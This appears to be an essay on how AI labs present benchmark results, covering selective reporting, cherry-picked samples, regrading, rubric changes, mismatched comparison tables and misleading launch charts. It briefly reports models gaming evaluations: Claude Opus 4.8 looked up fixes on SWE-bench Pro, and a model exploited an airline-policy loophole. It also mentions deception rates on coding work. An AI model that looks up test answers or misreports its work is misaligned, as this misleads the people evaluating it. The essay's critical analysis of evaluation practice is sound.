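If companies regularly hid bad results or tuned their models to the benchmarks they advertise, models should look better on those benchmarks than on others. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, tested this. They used a formula that puts models and benchmarks on one scale:

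$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ controls how sharply scores rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. Fitting the formula to many scores gives an estimate of each model's capability, even if the models were tested on different benchmarks.

The researchers then took 19 benchmarks created in 2024 or later. Companies had reported results on nine of them and not on the other ten. The researchers estimated the models' capabilities separately from each group, and the estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equivalent to two or three months of progress by the leading models.

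To find out whether chance could explain the gap, they repeatedly divided the benchmarks into two groups at random and measured the gap each time. Depending on which benchmark they used to fix the scale, 10% to 37% of the random divisions produced a gap at least as large as the real one. The test found no statistically significant sign that companies were tuning their models to benchmarks or reporting results strategically.

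This is useful evidence against a large effect across the industry. But with only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the gap it found was in the direction critics would expect. Google DeepMind funded the study and was one of the companies whose reporting it examined.

The test was also too coarse to detect several kinds of selection. A benchmark counted as reported if any of eight companies had published even one result on it. If OpenAI reported a benchmark and Meta left it out because its model did badly, the benchmark would still be in the reported group, and the test would miss Meta's omission. It would also miss a company dropping a benchmark from one announcement to the next. Because the test averages over models, a few with badly inflated scores could go unnoticed among many with honestly reported ones.

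The data may also understate the effect. The researchers' main purpose was to measure general capability, so they sensibly avoided collecting results from models that developers had heavily tuned to one benchmark. But this excluded some of the cases most useful for detecting gaming. Chatbot Arena wasn't among the benchmarks, so Maverick's chat version could not have affected the result. A better test would compare each company's published scores with outside tests of the released model on a list of benchmarks fixed in advance.

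### Sample outputs and the hand-picked micrograph

Launch announcements also show examples, such as a picture, a conversation or a program that the model wrote. An example can persuade more readers than a table of scores, and it is even easier to cherry-pick. Suppose an image model draws hands correctly in one picture out of ten. A developer who makes 20 pictures has an 88% chance of getting at least one with good hands, and can show that one without editing it.

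Biologists can do the same with a microscope. Suppose a protein appears in 30% of cells on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points between fields. A biologist who photographs 20 fields and prints the most striking one will typically show the protein in about 45% of cells. If the caption says "representative image", readers will assume that 45% is normal. This is one of the deceptions that can't be detected with Rossner and Yamada's detailed rules, because the printed picture would match the original file.

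An example is representative if it alone would give a reader roughly the right idea of what usually happens. A biologist with images of 20 microscope fields can count the cells in each, report the average and the spread, and print the field closest to the average. A model's outputs often have no single quantity to average, so it is better to choose examples at random, using a rule set before anyone reads the outputs. The developer can then say, for example, "These are the first outputs for five prompts drawn at random from all 500."

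A small random sample can still mislead. If a model passes 60% of tasks, three random examples will all be successes 22% of the time. The developer can prevent this by drawing three examples at random from the passes and two from the failures, which matches the score. Readers can use the same arithmetic to spot selection. Five random examples from this model would all be successes only 8% of the time, so if an announcement shows five examples and all are successes, they were probably not chosen at random.

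Hand-picked examples are acceptable if they are labelled as hand-picked. A developer may want to show the most a model can do, and the caption "best of 20 attempts" gives readers a fair idea of how often to expect that result. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run at Zero Energy was informative for anyone worried about how quickly an attack could succeed. A caption that calls the best of 20 "typical" is false, even though the output is real. Others can check the caption if the developer keeps all 20 outputs.

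## Changing outputs and grades after the run

A developer who shows the best of 20 outputs still shows what the model wrote. After a run, a developer can also change the outputs or their grades. Some of these changes are necessary for grading, but others credit the model with work it didn't do.

### Extracting the answer

A model usually answers a mathematics question in several paragraphs, and a program has to find the answer in them before grading it. A simple program might take the last number. If the model writes "The answer is 17. I checked it in 3 ways", the program reads 3 and marks a correct answer as wrong.

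A more lenient rule fixes this but can cause other errors. If the program accepts the right number anywhere in the text, a model can get credit for writing "either 17 or 19". Under a fair rule, the program grades only the final answer and marks two conflicting answers as wrong, and the rule applies to every output from every model.

Suppose the old rule finds no answer in 16 of 200 responses and marks 140 of the others correct, for a score of 70.0%. A developer who reads only those 16 and finds ten correct answers gets 75.0%. Applying a better rule to all 200 might also show that four of the 140 should have failed, because the old rule had matched a number from the middle of the working. The score would then be 146 out of 200, or 73.0%. The developer should keep the full responses so that others can try a different rule.

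### Fixing the format

Deleting the explanation around a program doesn't change what the program does, but adding a missing line does. A format fix is usually harmless if software could make it without knowing what a correct answer looks like. The exception is a task where the format matters, for example because another program has to read the output.

Anthropic describes two kinds of change in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. For three projects in SWE-bench Multimodal, a coding benchmark with screenshots in the bug reports, it changed how the test software prints results so that a program could read them. This did not affect which tests ran or what counted as a pass. On four other tasks, Anthropic stopped counting ten tests that failed at random on its machines. This changed the grading and could only raise the score. It was still reasonable, because random failures are little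 evidence about the model and Anthropic named every test it dropped, but it did not give the score with those tests included.

Evaluators can also adapt the test to the answer. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for a coding benchmark made by the AI company Cognition. If a model's solution uses a different function name from the one the tests expect, a language model edits the tests or the solution until they match. This would have solved the `get_annotation` problem in SWE-bench Verified. But the tool might also repair a real bug, and the tested model would get the credit. Evaluators can guard against this by saving every edit and checking that a solution they know is wrong still fails the adapted tests.

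### Trimming and redacting transcripts

A transcript records what a model wrote and did during a run. Publishers often shorten transcripts, and the image rules help separate fair cuts from deceptive ones.

Cropping a blot removes information, but what remains is still what the instrument recorded, and readers can see where the picture ends. Erasing a band is worse because it leaves clean background where there was a signal. Starting an excerpt at step 30 of a run is like cropping. Deleting steps 31 to 40 and closing the gap is like joining two lanes without a line between them, because readers will assume that step 41 directly followed step 30. Deleting the one sentence in which the model mentions finding the answer online is like erasing a band.

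Even an honest-looking crop can mislead, as in AMED's example of the cropped cells. If the model failed twice before step 30, an excerpt that starts there makes it look more reliable than it was. A good mark therefore gives the length of the cut and its contents:

> [Steps 31–40 cut for length. The model reads six files and runs the tests twice. Both runs fail.]

> [Three lines redacted: one reagent and two temperatures. An independent testing institute holds the full text.]

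Redaction is the right choice when a transcript contains dangerous instructions, but the gap should stay visible. If the developer replaces the passage with something harmless without saying so, readers will judge an output that the model never produced. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 links to a risk report with "Redacted" in the file name. A label like that is the minimum, and marking each gap is better because it lets readers judge how much is missing.

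Many models reason at length before they answer, and some developers publish only a summary of that reasoning. Leech and colleagues give OpenAI's o1 as an example and list this among the practices that prevent outsiders from checking results. A summary can be accurate and still leave out what matters. If OpenAI had seen only a summary of GPT-5.2's reasoning, it might have read that the model "worked out the required parameters" and missed the sign of contamination. Developers who publish a summary should label it, say who or what wrote it, and let an outside tester read the original.

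### Regrading by hand

Correcting a grader's false failures is acceptable only if developers look equally hard for its false passes, as the earlier example of rechecking only the failures showed. To make the search fair, evaluators can use blinded double marking, in which two people grade each output independently without knowing its original grade.

Suppose the developer in the 500-task example doubts its grader. The developer draws 60 of the 300 passes and 60 of the 180 failures at random, removes the grades and the model's name, and shuffles the 120 outputs together. Two programmers mark every output against written criteria. When they disagree, a third programmer decides, also without seeing the original grade.

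| Original grade | Both say pass | Both say fail | Disagree | Final passes | Final failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 passes | 54 | 3 | 3 | 55 | 5 |
| 60 failures | 5 | 51 | 4 | 6 | 54 |

The markers found six false failures and five false passes, so the developer might expect the score to rise. But the benchmark has more passes than failures. Five in 60 suggests 25 false passes among the 300, while six in 60 suggests 18 false failures among the 180:

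$$\frac{300 - 25 + 18}{500} = \frac{293}{500} = 58.6\%$$

Correcting only the false failures would give 318 out of 500, or 63.6%. Changing just the 11 wrong grades that the markers found would give 60.2%, which is also biased, because the markers read a third of the failures but only a fifth of the passes.

The estimate of 58.6% has a standard error of just over 2 points, so this sample is too small to show whether 60.0% is too high. The developer should either keep 60.0% and publish the estimate beside it, or have people mark all 480 outputs. It should also report that the two markers agreed on 113 of the 120, since frequent disagreement would mean the criteria were vague.

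Without blinding, a marker who knows that an output failed may look for a reason to pass it, especially if the marker works for the model's developer. Blinding is imperfect because an experienced marker may recognize a model's style.

### What checks of passing answers have found

False passes can be common. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written code changes. The maintainers would not have accepted many of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. Not all of these were false passes, because a maintainer can reject working code for its style.

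When a model can look up answers, rerunning the test with that loophole closed measures its ability better than regrading the original run. The coding-tool company Cursor used an AI agent to audit runs on SWE-bench Pro and found that in 63% of the tasks Claude Opus 4.8 solved at its highest effort setting, the model had looked up the fix instead of working it out. Regrading all of those as failures would cut its score from 87.1% to about 32%. But when Cursor blocked the sources of the fixes and ran the test again, Opus 4.8 scored 73.0%, so it could evidently solve many of the tasks without looking up the answer. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

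Anthropic used both AI and human graders when it tested Opus 5 on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires written proofs. The model wrote four solutions to each of six problems. A solution passed only if all three AI models on a panel judged it correct, and all 24 passed. Human experts then marked one solution per problem and gave each full marks, for a total of 42 out of 42. Anthropic had specified in advance that the experts would mark the first solution in each packet, so nobody could pick the best one. The experts' marks support the score of 42, but they are weak evidence about the other 18 solutions. If 39% of the panel's passes were wrong, six chosen at random would still all be correct about 5% of the time.

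Sometimes it is better to leave a disputed grade unchanged and explain it. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, when Opus 4.5 found the loophole in the airline's policy, Anthropic's launch post acknowledged that the benchmark had "technically scored this as a failure" and praised the model's problem solving. Readers could see the official result and decide whether they agreed.

### Changing the marking scheme

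A new marking scheme can affect every score at once because it changes the criteria, whereas regrading applies the same criteria more carefully. NIST says scoring must capture the evaluator's intent and resist attempts to game it, and a scheme that does neither needs to change. But a developer who has seen the results can choose the scheme that favors its model, which Leech and colleagues call "metric hacking".

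A change is easier to trust if the reason for it doesn't depend on any model's answers. In ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. When Anthropic ran this benchmark, it counted only tests that the original program passed. This rule is sound because a faithful copy should fail the same tests as the original.

Anthropic also corrected what it called "minor issues" in the answer key and grading of RiemannBench, a private set of 25 research-level mathematics problems. It graded all its results against the corrected version, so it treated its models equally. But each problem is worth 4 percentage points, so one wrong answer in the key could change a score by more than the gap between two models. Anthropic should have said how many answers it corrected and given the old scores.

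### FrontierCode 1.1

Cognition revised FrontierCode's grading within weeks of releasing the benchmark in June 2026. FrontierCode tests whether a model's code is good enough for a project's maintainers to accept. Its 150 tasks form the Extended set, and the 100 hardest form the Main set. Maintainers wrote the criteria for each task and designated some as blockers. A solution scores zero if it fails any blocker; otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

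Before release, the creators checked for false passes and false failures. Each task's author tried to pass with a deliberately wrong solution, then wrote a valid but unusual solution to see whether it would fail. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but describe it in one place as fewer false passes and in another as fewer errors of both kinds.

Even a carefully written blocker can be debatable. In one task, the model has to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The program's output was the same, but the solution failed a blocker and scored zero because a later change to the function could separate the lines. If the maintainers had made this an ordinary criterion, the solution could have received nearly full marks.

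Version 1.1 gives zero to runs in which the model consulted sources containing the solution, while still allowing legitimate internet use, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. The show notes by Wilson (2026), in *What I learned from cheating clankers*, a podcast episode, also mention "rubric changes". The scores for version 1.0 below come from Lu and colleagues and Digital Applied, and those for version 1.1 from Anthropic's Opus 5 system card:

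| Model and set | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Main | 46.3% | 53.5% | +7.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Main | 34.3% | 46.5% | +12.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Extended | 51.8% | 59.6% | +7.8 points |

Giving more runs zero can't raise a score, so something else must have caused the 12.2-point increase. The changes to the criteria are the most likely cause, though wider internet access could also have helped. If a typical solution earns 80% of the marks once it no longer fails a blocker, relaxing blockers on about 15 of the 100 Main tasks would explain the increase.

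The gains were also uneven. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 on the Main set shrank from 12 points to 7. If the same tasks stayed in each set, Opus 4.8 scored about 87% on the 50 easier tasks before the revision and 86% after it, so its whole gain came from the harder tasks. Some of those may have seemed hard partly because the marking was too strict.

The old scores are still in the original announcement, which Cognition links to. But a reader who compares June's 34.3% with July's 46.5% and misses the version numbers will think that Opus 4.8 improved by 12 points in a month. The revision is acceptable if every score appears with its version number. Grading the same saved outputs under both schemes would best show the revision's effect, because new runs also vary by chance. Outsiders can't do this because Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination.

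Cognition also has a stake in the results. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the company's coding model with a score of 50.0% on version 1.1. In October, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) listed old and new scores side by side for eight models. SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth, with 23.9%, which suggests that Cognition didn't design the new version to favor its own model. Version 2.0 has new and larger tasks as well as 43% more blockers, so the drop doesn't show the effect of marking alone.

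Other revisions have had effects of similar size. A post collected by the link aggregator Backlist reports that repairing 31% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised every model's score by 6 to 12 points.

When Anthropic tested Opus 5 on FrontierCode 1.1, the grader penalized the model for making unrequested improvements at higher effort settings. Adding a brief instruction to stay within the task recovered most of the lost performance. Anthropic reported the scores without that instruction, which kept them comparable with other models' scores. It also disclosed the instruction's effect, so readers knew the problem was easy to fix.

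Benchmark owners could keep a dated list of changes to their grading, like the list of edits in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, which includes corrections as small as removing a repeated "of".

### Editing the output

Suppose one of the 180 failed programs in the 500-task example is missing a bracket. If a developer adds it and counts the task as a pass, the result reflects what the model and a person did together instead of what the model did alone. This is equivalent to copying a band into an empty lane, even if the model's program was almost correct. Leech and colleagues describe a related practice in which people guide a system during a task and then report their own judgment as the system's performance.

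Such edits are honest only if the developer reports the result as joint work. A developer could write, "The model passed 300 tasks. A programmer made 12 more solutions work by changing one line in each." That information could be useful to a company whose programmers will check the model's code anyway, but the model's score is still 60.0%.

### Google's Gemini video

Google launched its Gemini models on December 6, 2023, with a video it had made using still images and typed prompts, as BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reports. The video seemed to show the model watching a person draw, hold up objects and play games, and replying aloud at once as the person talked to it. SiliconANGLE (2023) describes the hint Google gave the model in the hand-gesture game.

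| Scene | What viewers saw | What Google gave the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber duck | The model identifies the material after hearing about the squeak | A still image and a typed explanation that the duck squeaks |
| Cups and ball | The model follows the ball as a person moves the cups | The ball's starting position and still images of the swaps |
| Rock, paper, scissors | The model recognizes the game from hand movements | A series of images and the words "Hint: it's a game" |
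| World map | The model invents a guessing game when asked for an idea | The rules of the game, with examples of a right and a wrong answer |

The timing also differed. Android Authority reported that in a later demonstration by Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, the model took four to five seconds to produce a text reply.

Google disclosed some of this in the video's YouTube description, where it said it had reduced the delays and shortened the model's outputs. The description also linked to a blog post, published at the same time, that explained the images and prompts. But people who only watched the video saw neither. Business Insider notes that the disclaimer appeared only on YouTube, while a post of the video by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, drew more than 7 million views.

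Fortune (2023) reports that Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, called the video "completely real" a few days later and said that all the prompts and responses were real. That defense works best for the shortened outputs, since cutting a long answer is like cropping an image. It fails for the map scene, because viewers heard a request to invent a game, while the real prompt had supplied the game. Replacing the question in this way changes what the answer is evidence of.

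Viewers could hear someone speaking and the model replying, so they had little reason to doubt that the demonstration was live, although Android Authority points out that Google never said it was. The video was misleading despite the disclosure in the blog post. Without that post, it would be fair to call the map scene "falsified", because the people who made it knew what they had typed. An on-screen caption such as "typed prompts and still images; replies sped up" would have corrected the impression of a live conversation, but Google would also have had to show the real prompt for the map scene. Quartz reports that Google labeled its next demonstrations, released the following week, "live".

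### Whether filters are part of the product

Many products check each answer before showing it, and may block it, rewrite it or pass the request to another model. A developer might object that the filtered output is the true result, since customers never see the unfiltered output, and that reporting anything else would misdescribe the product.

The objection is correct if the filter ran automatically during the test, in the same form that customers get, and the report presents the score as the score of the product. Fable 5's results on FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult technical tasks, meet these conditions. Anthropic reports that safety filters intervened in 26% of the trials and handed requests to the older Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 33.7%, and a customer with similar tasks should expect about the same result.

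The same score is a weaker measure of the underlying model. Opus 4.8 scored 18.7% by itself. If the affected trials succeeded at that rate, Fable 5 scored about 39% on the rest. This is a rough estimate, because the filters may have intervened on unusually hard tasks, and Opus 4.8 sometimes took over partway through. But the gap matters to the vetted partners that Anthropic allows to use the less restricted Mythos 5, and safety testers need results both with and without filters.

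The objection doesn't apply to changes that employees make by hand after a run, since no employee will correct the answers that customers receive. It also doesn't apply to a filter that uses the benchmark's hidden tests to discard wrong answers, because customers' tasks don't come with hidden tests. If the developer builds a new filter after studying the failures, it should test the filtered product on new tasks, because the filter may catch only the mistakes in the old ones.

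## Putting results side by side in tables and charts

A score of 33.7% means little to most readers until they see how other models did on the same test, so launch announcements put a new model in a table beside its rivals. Often the developer tested only its own model, copied one rival's score from an announcement published months earlier, and took another from a public leaderboard. Such a table is like a blot assembled from lanes of different gels. Every score may be genuine, but readers will compare them as if all the models had been tested under the same conditions.

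Labeling each score in a table with its source, date, harness and effort setting (which controls how much a model reasons before it answers) serves the same purpose as drawing a thin line between spliced lanes in a gel image. Neither the label nor the line makes the results comparable.

When Google launched Gemini in December 2023, it announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, ahead of GPT-4's 86.4%. Small print under the numbers showed that Gemini's score came from a method that samples 32 answers per question, and GPT-4's from single answers after five example questions. Google's technical report also gave matched results, which show that the announcement compared Gemini's higher score with GPT-4's lower one. Gemini led by 90.0% to 87.3% with the 32-answer method but trailed by 83.7% to 86.4% with single answers.

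### Four launches in one week

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all announced models in the first week of September 2026. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) described Meta as trying to keep pace with the other three. Marie (2026) pointed out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that a reader who collected the four companies' results on DeepSWE would have put Meta first and Anthropic last. DeepSWE is a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks, and the company DataCurve runs its public leaderboard.

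| Model | DeepSWE score | Known conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% | Meta's own test, with the harness mini-swe-agent at maximum effort |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | OpenAI's own test, best result at any effort; harness not named |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% | Probably the same result as the leaderboard's 74%, from mini-swe-agent at high effort |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | Anthropic's own test, average of five runs at maximum effort; harness not named |

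Each task is worth about 0.9 points, so fewer than two tasks separate first place from third. OpenAI's choice of the best effort setting could explain a gap of that size, just as publishing the best of five runs added about 1.7 points in the earlier example.

Fable 5.1's last place is harder to interpret. In OpenAI's table, the older Claude Opus 5 scores 73.7% on DeepSWE, 6.3 points above Fable 5.1, although Fable 5.1 beats Opus 5 on most other tests. Fable 5.1 may be worse at these tasks, but the gap could also come from the harness, because Opus 5's score matches the leaderboard's while Fable 5.1's comes from Anthropic's own test. After reading Fable 5.1's failures, Anthropic also reported that DeepSWE's hidden tests failed some of its solutions for being more thorough than the task required. Other models may have lost points in the same way.

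Meta's score came from the model's maximum effort setting, which developers could not yet use. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* (2026) reports that Meta was holding that setting back for more safety testing. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the best available setting 61 points on its index of general ability, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and behind Fable 5.1, which scored 66. Meta's product page, *Meet Muse Spark 1.3*, claims only that the model "performs competitively" on several coding tests. The evidence supports that claim better than a claim to first place.

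People also tend to drop labels when they repeat someone else's number. The first version of Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4, but It Is Still Missing* (2026), an article on a developer blog, described Meta's own comparison as a third-party leaderboard result, according to a note in the current version. On September 4, the DeepSWE leaderboard did not list Muse Spark 1.3.

### One model with several scores

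The September tables disagree even about the same model. Here are three companies' figures for Claude Opus 5, with Meta's as Marie quotes them:

| Benchmark | Anthropic's table | OpenAI's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 75.4% | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.3% |

For OSWorld 2.0, much of the explanation is public. Anthropic used a revised task set from August 2026, along with its own fixes to the setup and grading, and warned that its results were not directly comparable with those from earlier releases. OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access, with the official settings. The benchmark's creators had tested Opus 5 on that subset. All these figures include partial credit for unfinished tasks. If only completed tasks count, Opus 5 scores 39.6% in Anthropic's test.

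OpenAI was right to compare Astra's 72.6% with Opus 5's 70.2% rather than the 75.4% Opus 5 scored in Anthropic's test, because the first two scores come from the same subset of tasks. The choice also favored OpenAI's model, since Astra beats the lower Opus 5 score but not the higher one. OpenAI left Fable 5.1's cell blank because it has no score on that subset. In Anthropic's test, Fable 5.1 scored 77.9%, 2.5 points above Opus 5. With the same lead on OpenAI's subset, it would score about 72.7%, level with Astra. That estimate is rough, but it is a reason to doubt OpenAI's heading, "The world's best computer use model".

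The AutomationBench figures are too far apart to combine. Anthropic's come from the benchmark's leaderboard, which uses a private set of tasks. Meta may have used different tasks or a more lenient scoring rule. Tenten gives Muse Spark's score in Meta's table as 49.4%. Placing that score next to Astra's 41.4% from OpenAI's table makes Muse Spark look clearly better, even though Muse Spark is slightly behind Opus 5 in Meta's table and Opus 5 is far behind Astra in OpenAI's.

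A table that mixes scores from two sources is easier to defend when a model tested by both gets similar scores. If the scores are very different, readers should not compare other models across those sources. The shared model, such as Opus 5, works like the loading control on a blot, the band that should be equally dark in every lane. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, Anthropic measured Opus 5 at 52.3% and Fable 5 at 42.0%, while the public leaderboard gives 51.8% and 44.5%. These differences are within the noise, so Anthropic could reasonably add the leaderboard's 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to its own table.

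When two tables include the same model, a difference in its scores can show that the tables aren't directly comparable, but readers can't use that difference to convert one table's scores to the other's. Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench by 7.3 points in Anthropic's table but by 3.6 in Meta's, so subtracting a fixed amount from Meta's scores would not reproduce Anthropic's.

### Which companies disclosed their sources

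Google and Meta were the most explicit about where their comparison scores came from. Google's methodology page, as Marie describes it, states that rivals' scores are the ones their developers published unless it names another source. It names the leaderboards used for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, and notes that Opus 5's OSWorld score came from Anthropic's announcement. Meta said its comparison scores came from its own tests, official leaderboards or rivals' publications, and that it took the DeepSWE scores from the leaderboard.

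But these explanations were on separate pages. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), which accompanies the model, refers readers elsewhere for the methodology. Google's launch post, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, simply claims that the model "outperforms most larger frontier models" on DeepSWE, where its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was about one task.

Anthropic noted under its main table that competitors' figures came from the competitors' own publications or from leaderboards. It gave more detail for individual benchmarks. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the system card lists the harness, effort setting, number of runs and standard error, and attributes the rival's score to the leaderboard.

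OpenAI attached footnotes to some rivals' scores but gave no source for those on DeepSWE or Terminal-Bench. Marie had to infer that OpenAI had copied them, because whole groups of numbers matched Anthropic's. The Terminal-Bench row no longer fully matches. Marie quotes it as giving Fable 5 42.0% and Opus 5 52.3%, but OpenAI's page now has 44.5% and 52.6%, so the company may have edited it. The row still mixes sources, with Fable 5's 44.5% taken from the leaderboard and Fable 5.1's 55.8% from Anthropic. Fable 5.1's improvement over Fable 5 is therefore 11.3 points in OpenAI's table and 13.8 in Anthropic's.

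OpenAI did include results on which its model lost. Its table shows Astra at 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam and Fable 5.1 at 65.0%.

### Quoting a rival's score or testing the rival again

Marie thinks it is acceptable for a developer to quote a rival's published score if it names the source and the test conditions match. This can be fairer than running a new test, because the rival's engineers know which settings suit their model and want it to do well, while a competitor has little reason to spend a week improving them. Meta cautioned that it had configured other companies' models on a best-effort basis. When it had several comparable scores for a model, it chose the highest, which is sensible because it limits the harm from a badly run test.

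The argument for retesting models is that small differences in method can affect scores more than the choice of model does. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.8 on Toolathlon, a test of office tools, were 3.7 points higher than the public leaderboard's. The leaderboard had counted 11 of 324 attempts as failures because its software produced no record of them, which accounts for up to 3.4 points. The choice of grader can have an even larger effect. On the research benchmark DRACO, changing the model that grades the answers can move scores by 10 to 25 points, but it leaves the ranking intact. Using one grader for every model would therefore give the right order on DRACO, while a table of quoted scores might not.

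Marie objects mainly to unequal treatment. A developer may test its new model with the latest harness and the highest effort, after trying many configurations, and compare the result with an old score that a rival got with less effort. Suppose the developer in the 500-task example spends two months improving its harness and raises its model's score from 60.0% to 64.0%. A rival scored 61.0% with a standard harness. The developer can truthfully report both numbers, but nobody knows what the rival would have scored after the same two months of work. Marie cites researchers who raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a coding test by 10.7 points without changing the model.

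OpenAI's FrontierCode results are a smaller, real case. OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions to avoid unrelated changes and follow each project's conventions, behaviors close to what FrontierCode rewards. Anthropic's published scores for Fable 5.1, like its earlier ones for Opus 5, came from runs without such instructions. On the 100 hardest tasks, OpenAI's table shows Astra at 53.3% and Fable 5.1 at 50.9%, a gap that the extra instructions might explain.

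OpenAI printed the instructions in full and said it had not optimized them for the test. They also resemble the ones Astra receives in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Using them is therefore acceptable, but OpenAI should also have reported the score without them. Astra still came slightly behind the older Fable 5, at 53.5%.

A developer can avoid much of this by publishing two results for its own model, one with a standard harness that its rivals have also used and one with its own. For the 500-task example, suppose the standard result is the 58.0% from the earlier disclosure, and the improved harness gives 62.0% under the same rules:

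| Model | Score | Source and date | Harness | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our model | 58.0% | Our test, September 2026 | Standard | High |
| Rival | 61.0% | Public leaderboard, August 2026 | Standard | High |
| Our model | 62.0% | Our test, September 2026 | Our own, tuned for two months | High |

Readers can compare the first two rows if both testers treated crashes and cheating the same way. The third row shows what customers of the full product can expect. Printing 62.0% in bold as the winner would be wrong.

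Outside testers solve part of the problem by using one harness for every model. The DeepSWE leaderboard, for example, runs all its models with mini-swe-agent and publishes an uncertainty range for each. But any single harness suits some models better than others, as with ARC-AGI-3.

### Cut axes and missing error bars

A chart can mislead even if every number behind it is comparable. Readers of a bar chart compare the lengths of the bars, so the lengths should be proportional to the scores, which requires the vertical axis to start at zero. Muse Spark's 75.4% on DeepSWE is 1.12 times Fable 5.1's 67.4%, but on an axis that starts at 65%, its bar would be more than four times as tall (10.4 units versus 2.4). Starting the axis at 65% subtracts the same amount from every bar, just as subtracting 60 from every pixel in the earlier example made one glowing cell vanish.

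A cut axis can still be useful. A rise from 97% to 99% removes two-thirds of the failures but would be nearly invisible on an axis from 0% to 100%. The developer can plot the failure rates, 3% and 1%, on an axis that starts at zero, or keep the cut axis and use dots, which readers judge by position instead of length. If the developer uses bars on a cut axis, the caption should mention the cut. Anthropic does this under one chart in the Fable 5.1 system card, explaining that the axes do not start at the lowest possible score and that this magnifies the differences between bars.

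Error bars show readers which differences might be due to chance. Tenten notes that Meta gave no range for its 75.4% on DeepSWE. With 113 tasks, the simple formula gives a standard error of about 4 points, so a 95% interval would run from about 67% to 83%. Even if all the models attempted the same tasks, a lead of one or two points would be weak evidence that one model is better.

An error bar can also be too short. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 ten times on each of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science and reported a score of 52.6%. Treating the 700 runs as independent would give a standard error of 1.9 points. Anthropic instead reports standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points for the models it tested, because a model tends to either succeed or fail on nearly all its attempts at a given task. A caption should therefore state whether the error bars cover only the variation between runs or also the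 choice of tasks.

### The GPT-5 launch charts

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in a livestream on August 7, 2025, and some of the bars in its charts didn't match their labels. One chart showed scores on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Label | Bar on screen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 74.9% | The tallest |
| GPT-5 without it | 52.8% | Taller than o3's |
| OpenAI o3 | 69.1% | The same height as GPT-4o's |
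| GPT-4o | 30.8% | The same height as o3's |

Drawn to scale, o3's bar would have been more than twice as tall as GPT-4o's and taller than the bar for GPT-5 without extended reasoning. Viewers who looked only at the bars would have thought GPT-5 was much further ahead of o3 than it was.

Another chart showed how often models deceived users, for example about coding work they had not done. For coding, the labels showed a deception rate of 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, but GPT-5's bar was shorter. GPT-5's label was wrong, and the correct figure was 16.5%, as OpenAI's launch page showed. The error made GPT-5 look worse than the older o3.

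Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the mistake a "mega chart screwup" and pointed to the correct charts on the company's website. An OpenAI employee apologized for an "unintentional chart crime".

These were probably honest errors. One made GPT-5 look better and the other made it look worse, whereas Potti's changes to patient records consistently helped his predictor. The numbers in the first chart were right and visible, so many viewers spotted the fault within hours. Showing the charts at a major launch was still careless. Software that draws bars directly from the data would have prevented the first error, and a second person comparing the slides with the data would have caught both.

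### Which changes to graphics experts accept

Averaging five runs changes the data by replacing five numbers with one, while cutting a chart's axis changes only how the data is presented. If changing data were always worse than changing its presentation, averaging would be the more suspicious step. In *May (A)I Beautify Your Visualization?* (2026), Borkiewicz, Li and colleagues at the University of Utah collected evidence on whether experts judge scientific graphics by that rule.

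In a survey, 95 people who research, make or use scientific visualizations each viewed 15 changes to a computer-generated scene with a teapot, in animations that switched between the original and the altered version. They rated how acceptable each change would be if a person had made it, on a six-point scale from 0 to 5. They then rated the same changes again, imagining that an AI system had made them.

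| Change made by a person | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Moving the camera | 3.38 |
| Smoothing the data | 3.27 |
| Changing the lighting | 3.19 |
| Moving an object | 1.71 |
| Leaving out a feature | 1.62 |
| Adding a feature | 1.61 |
| Changing a shape | 1.40 |

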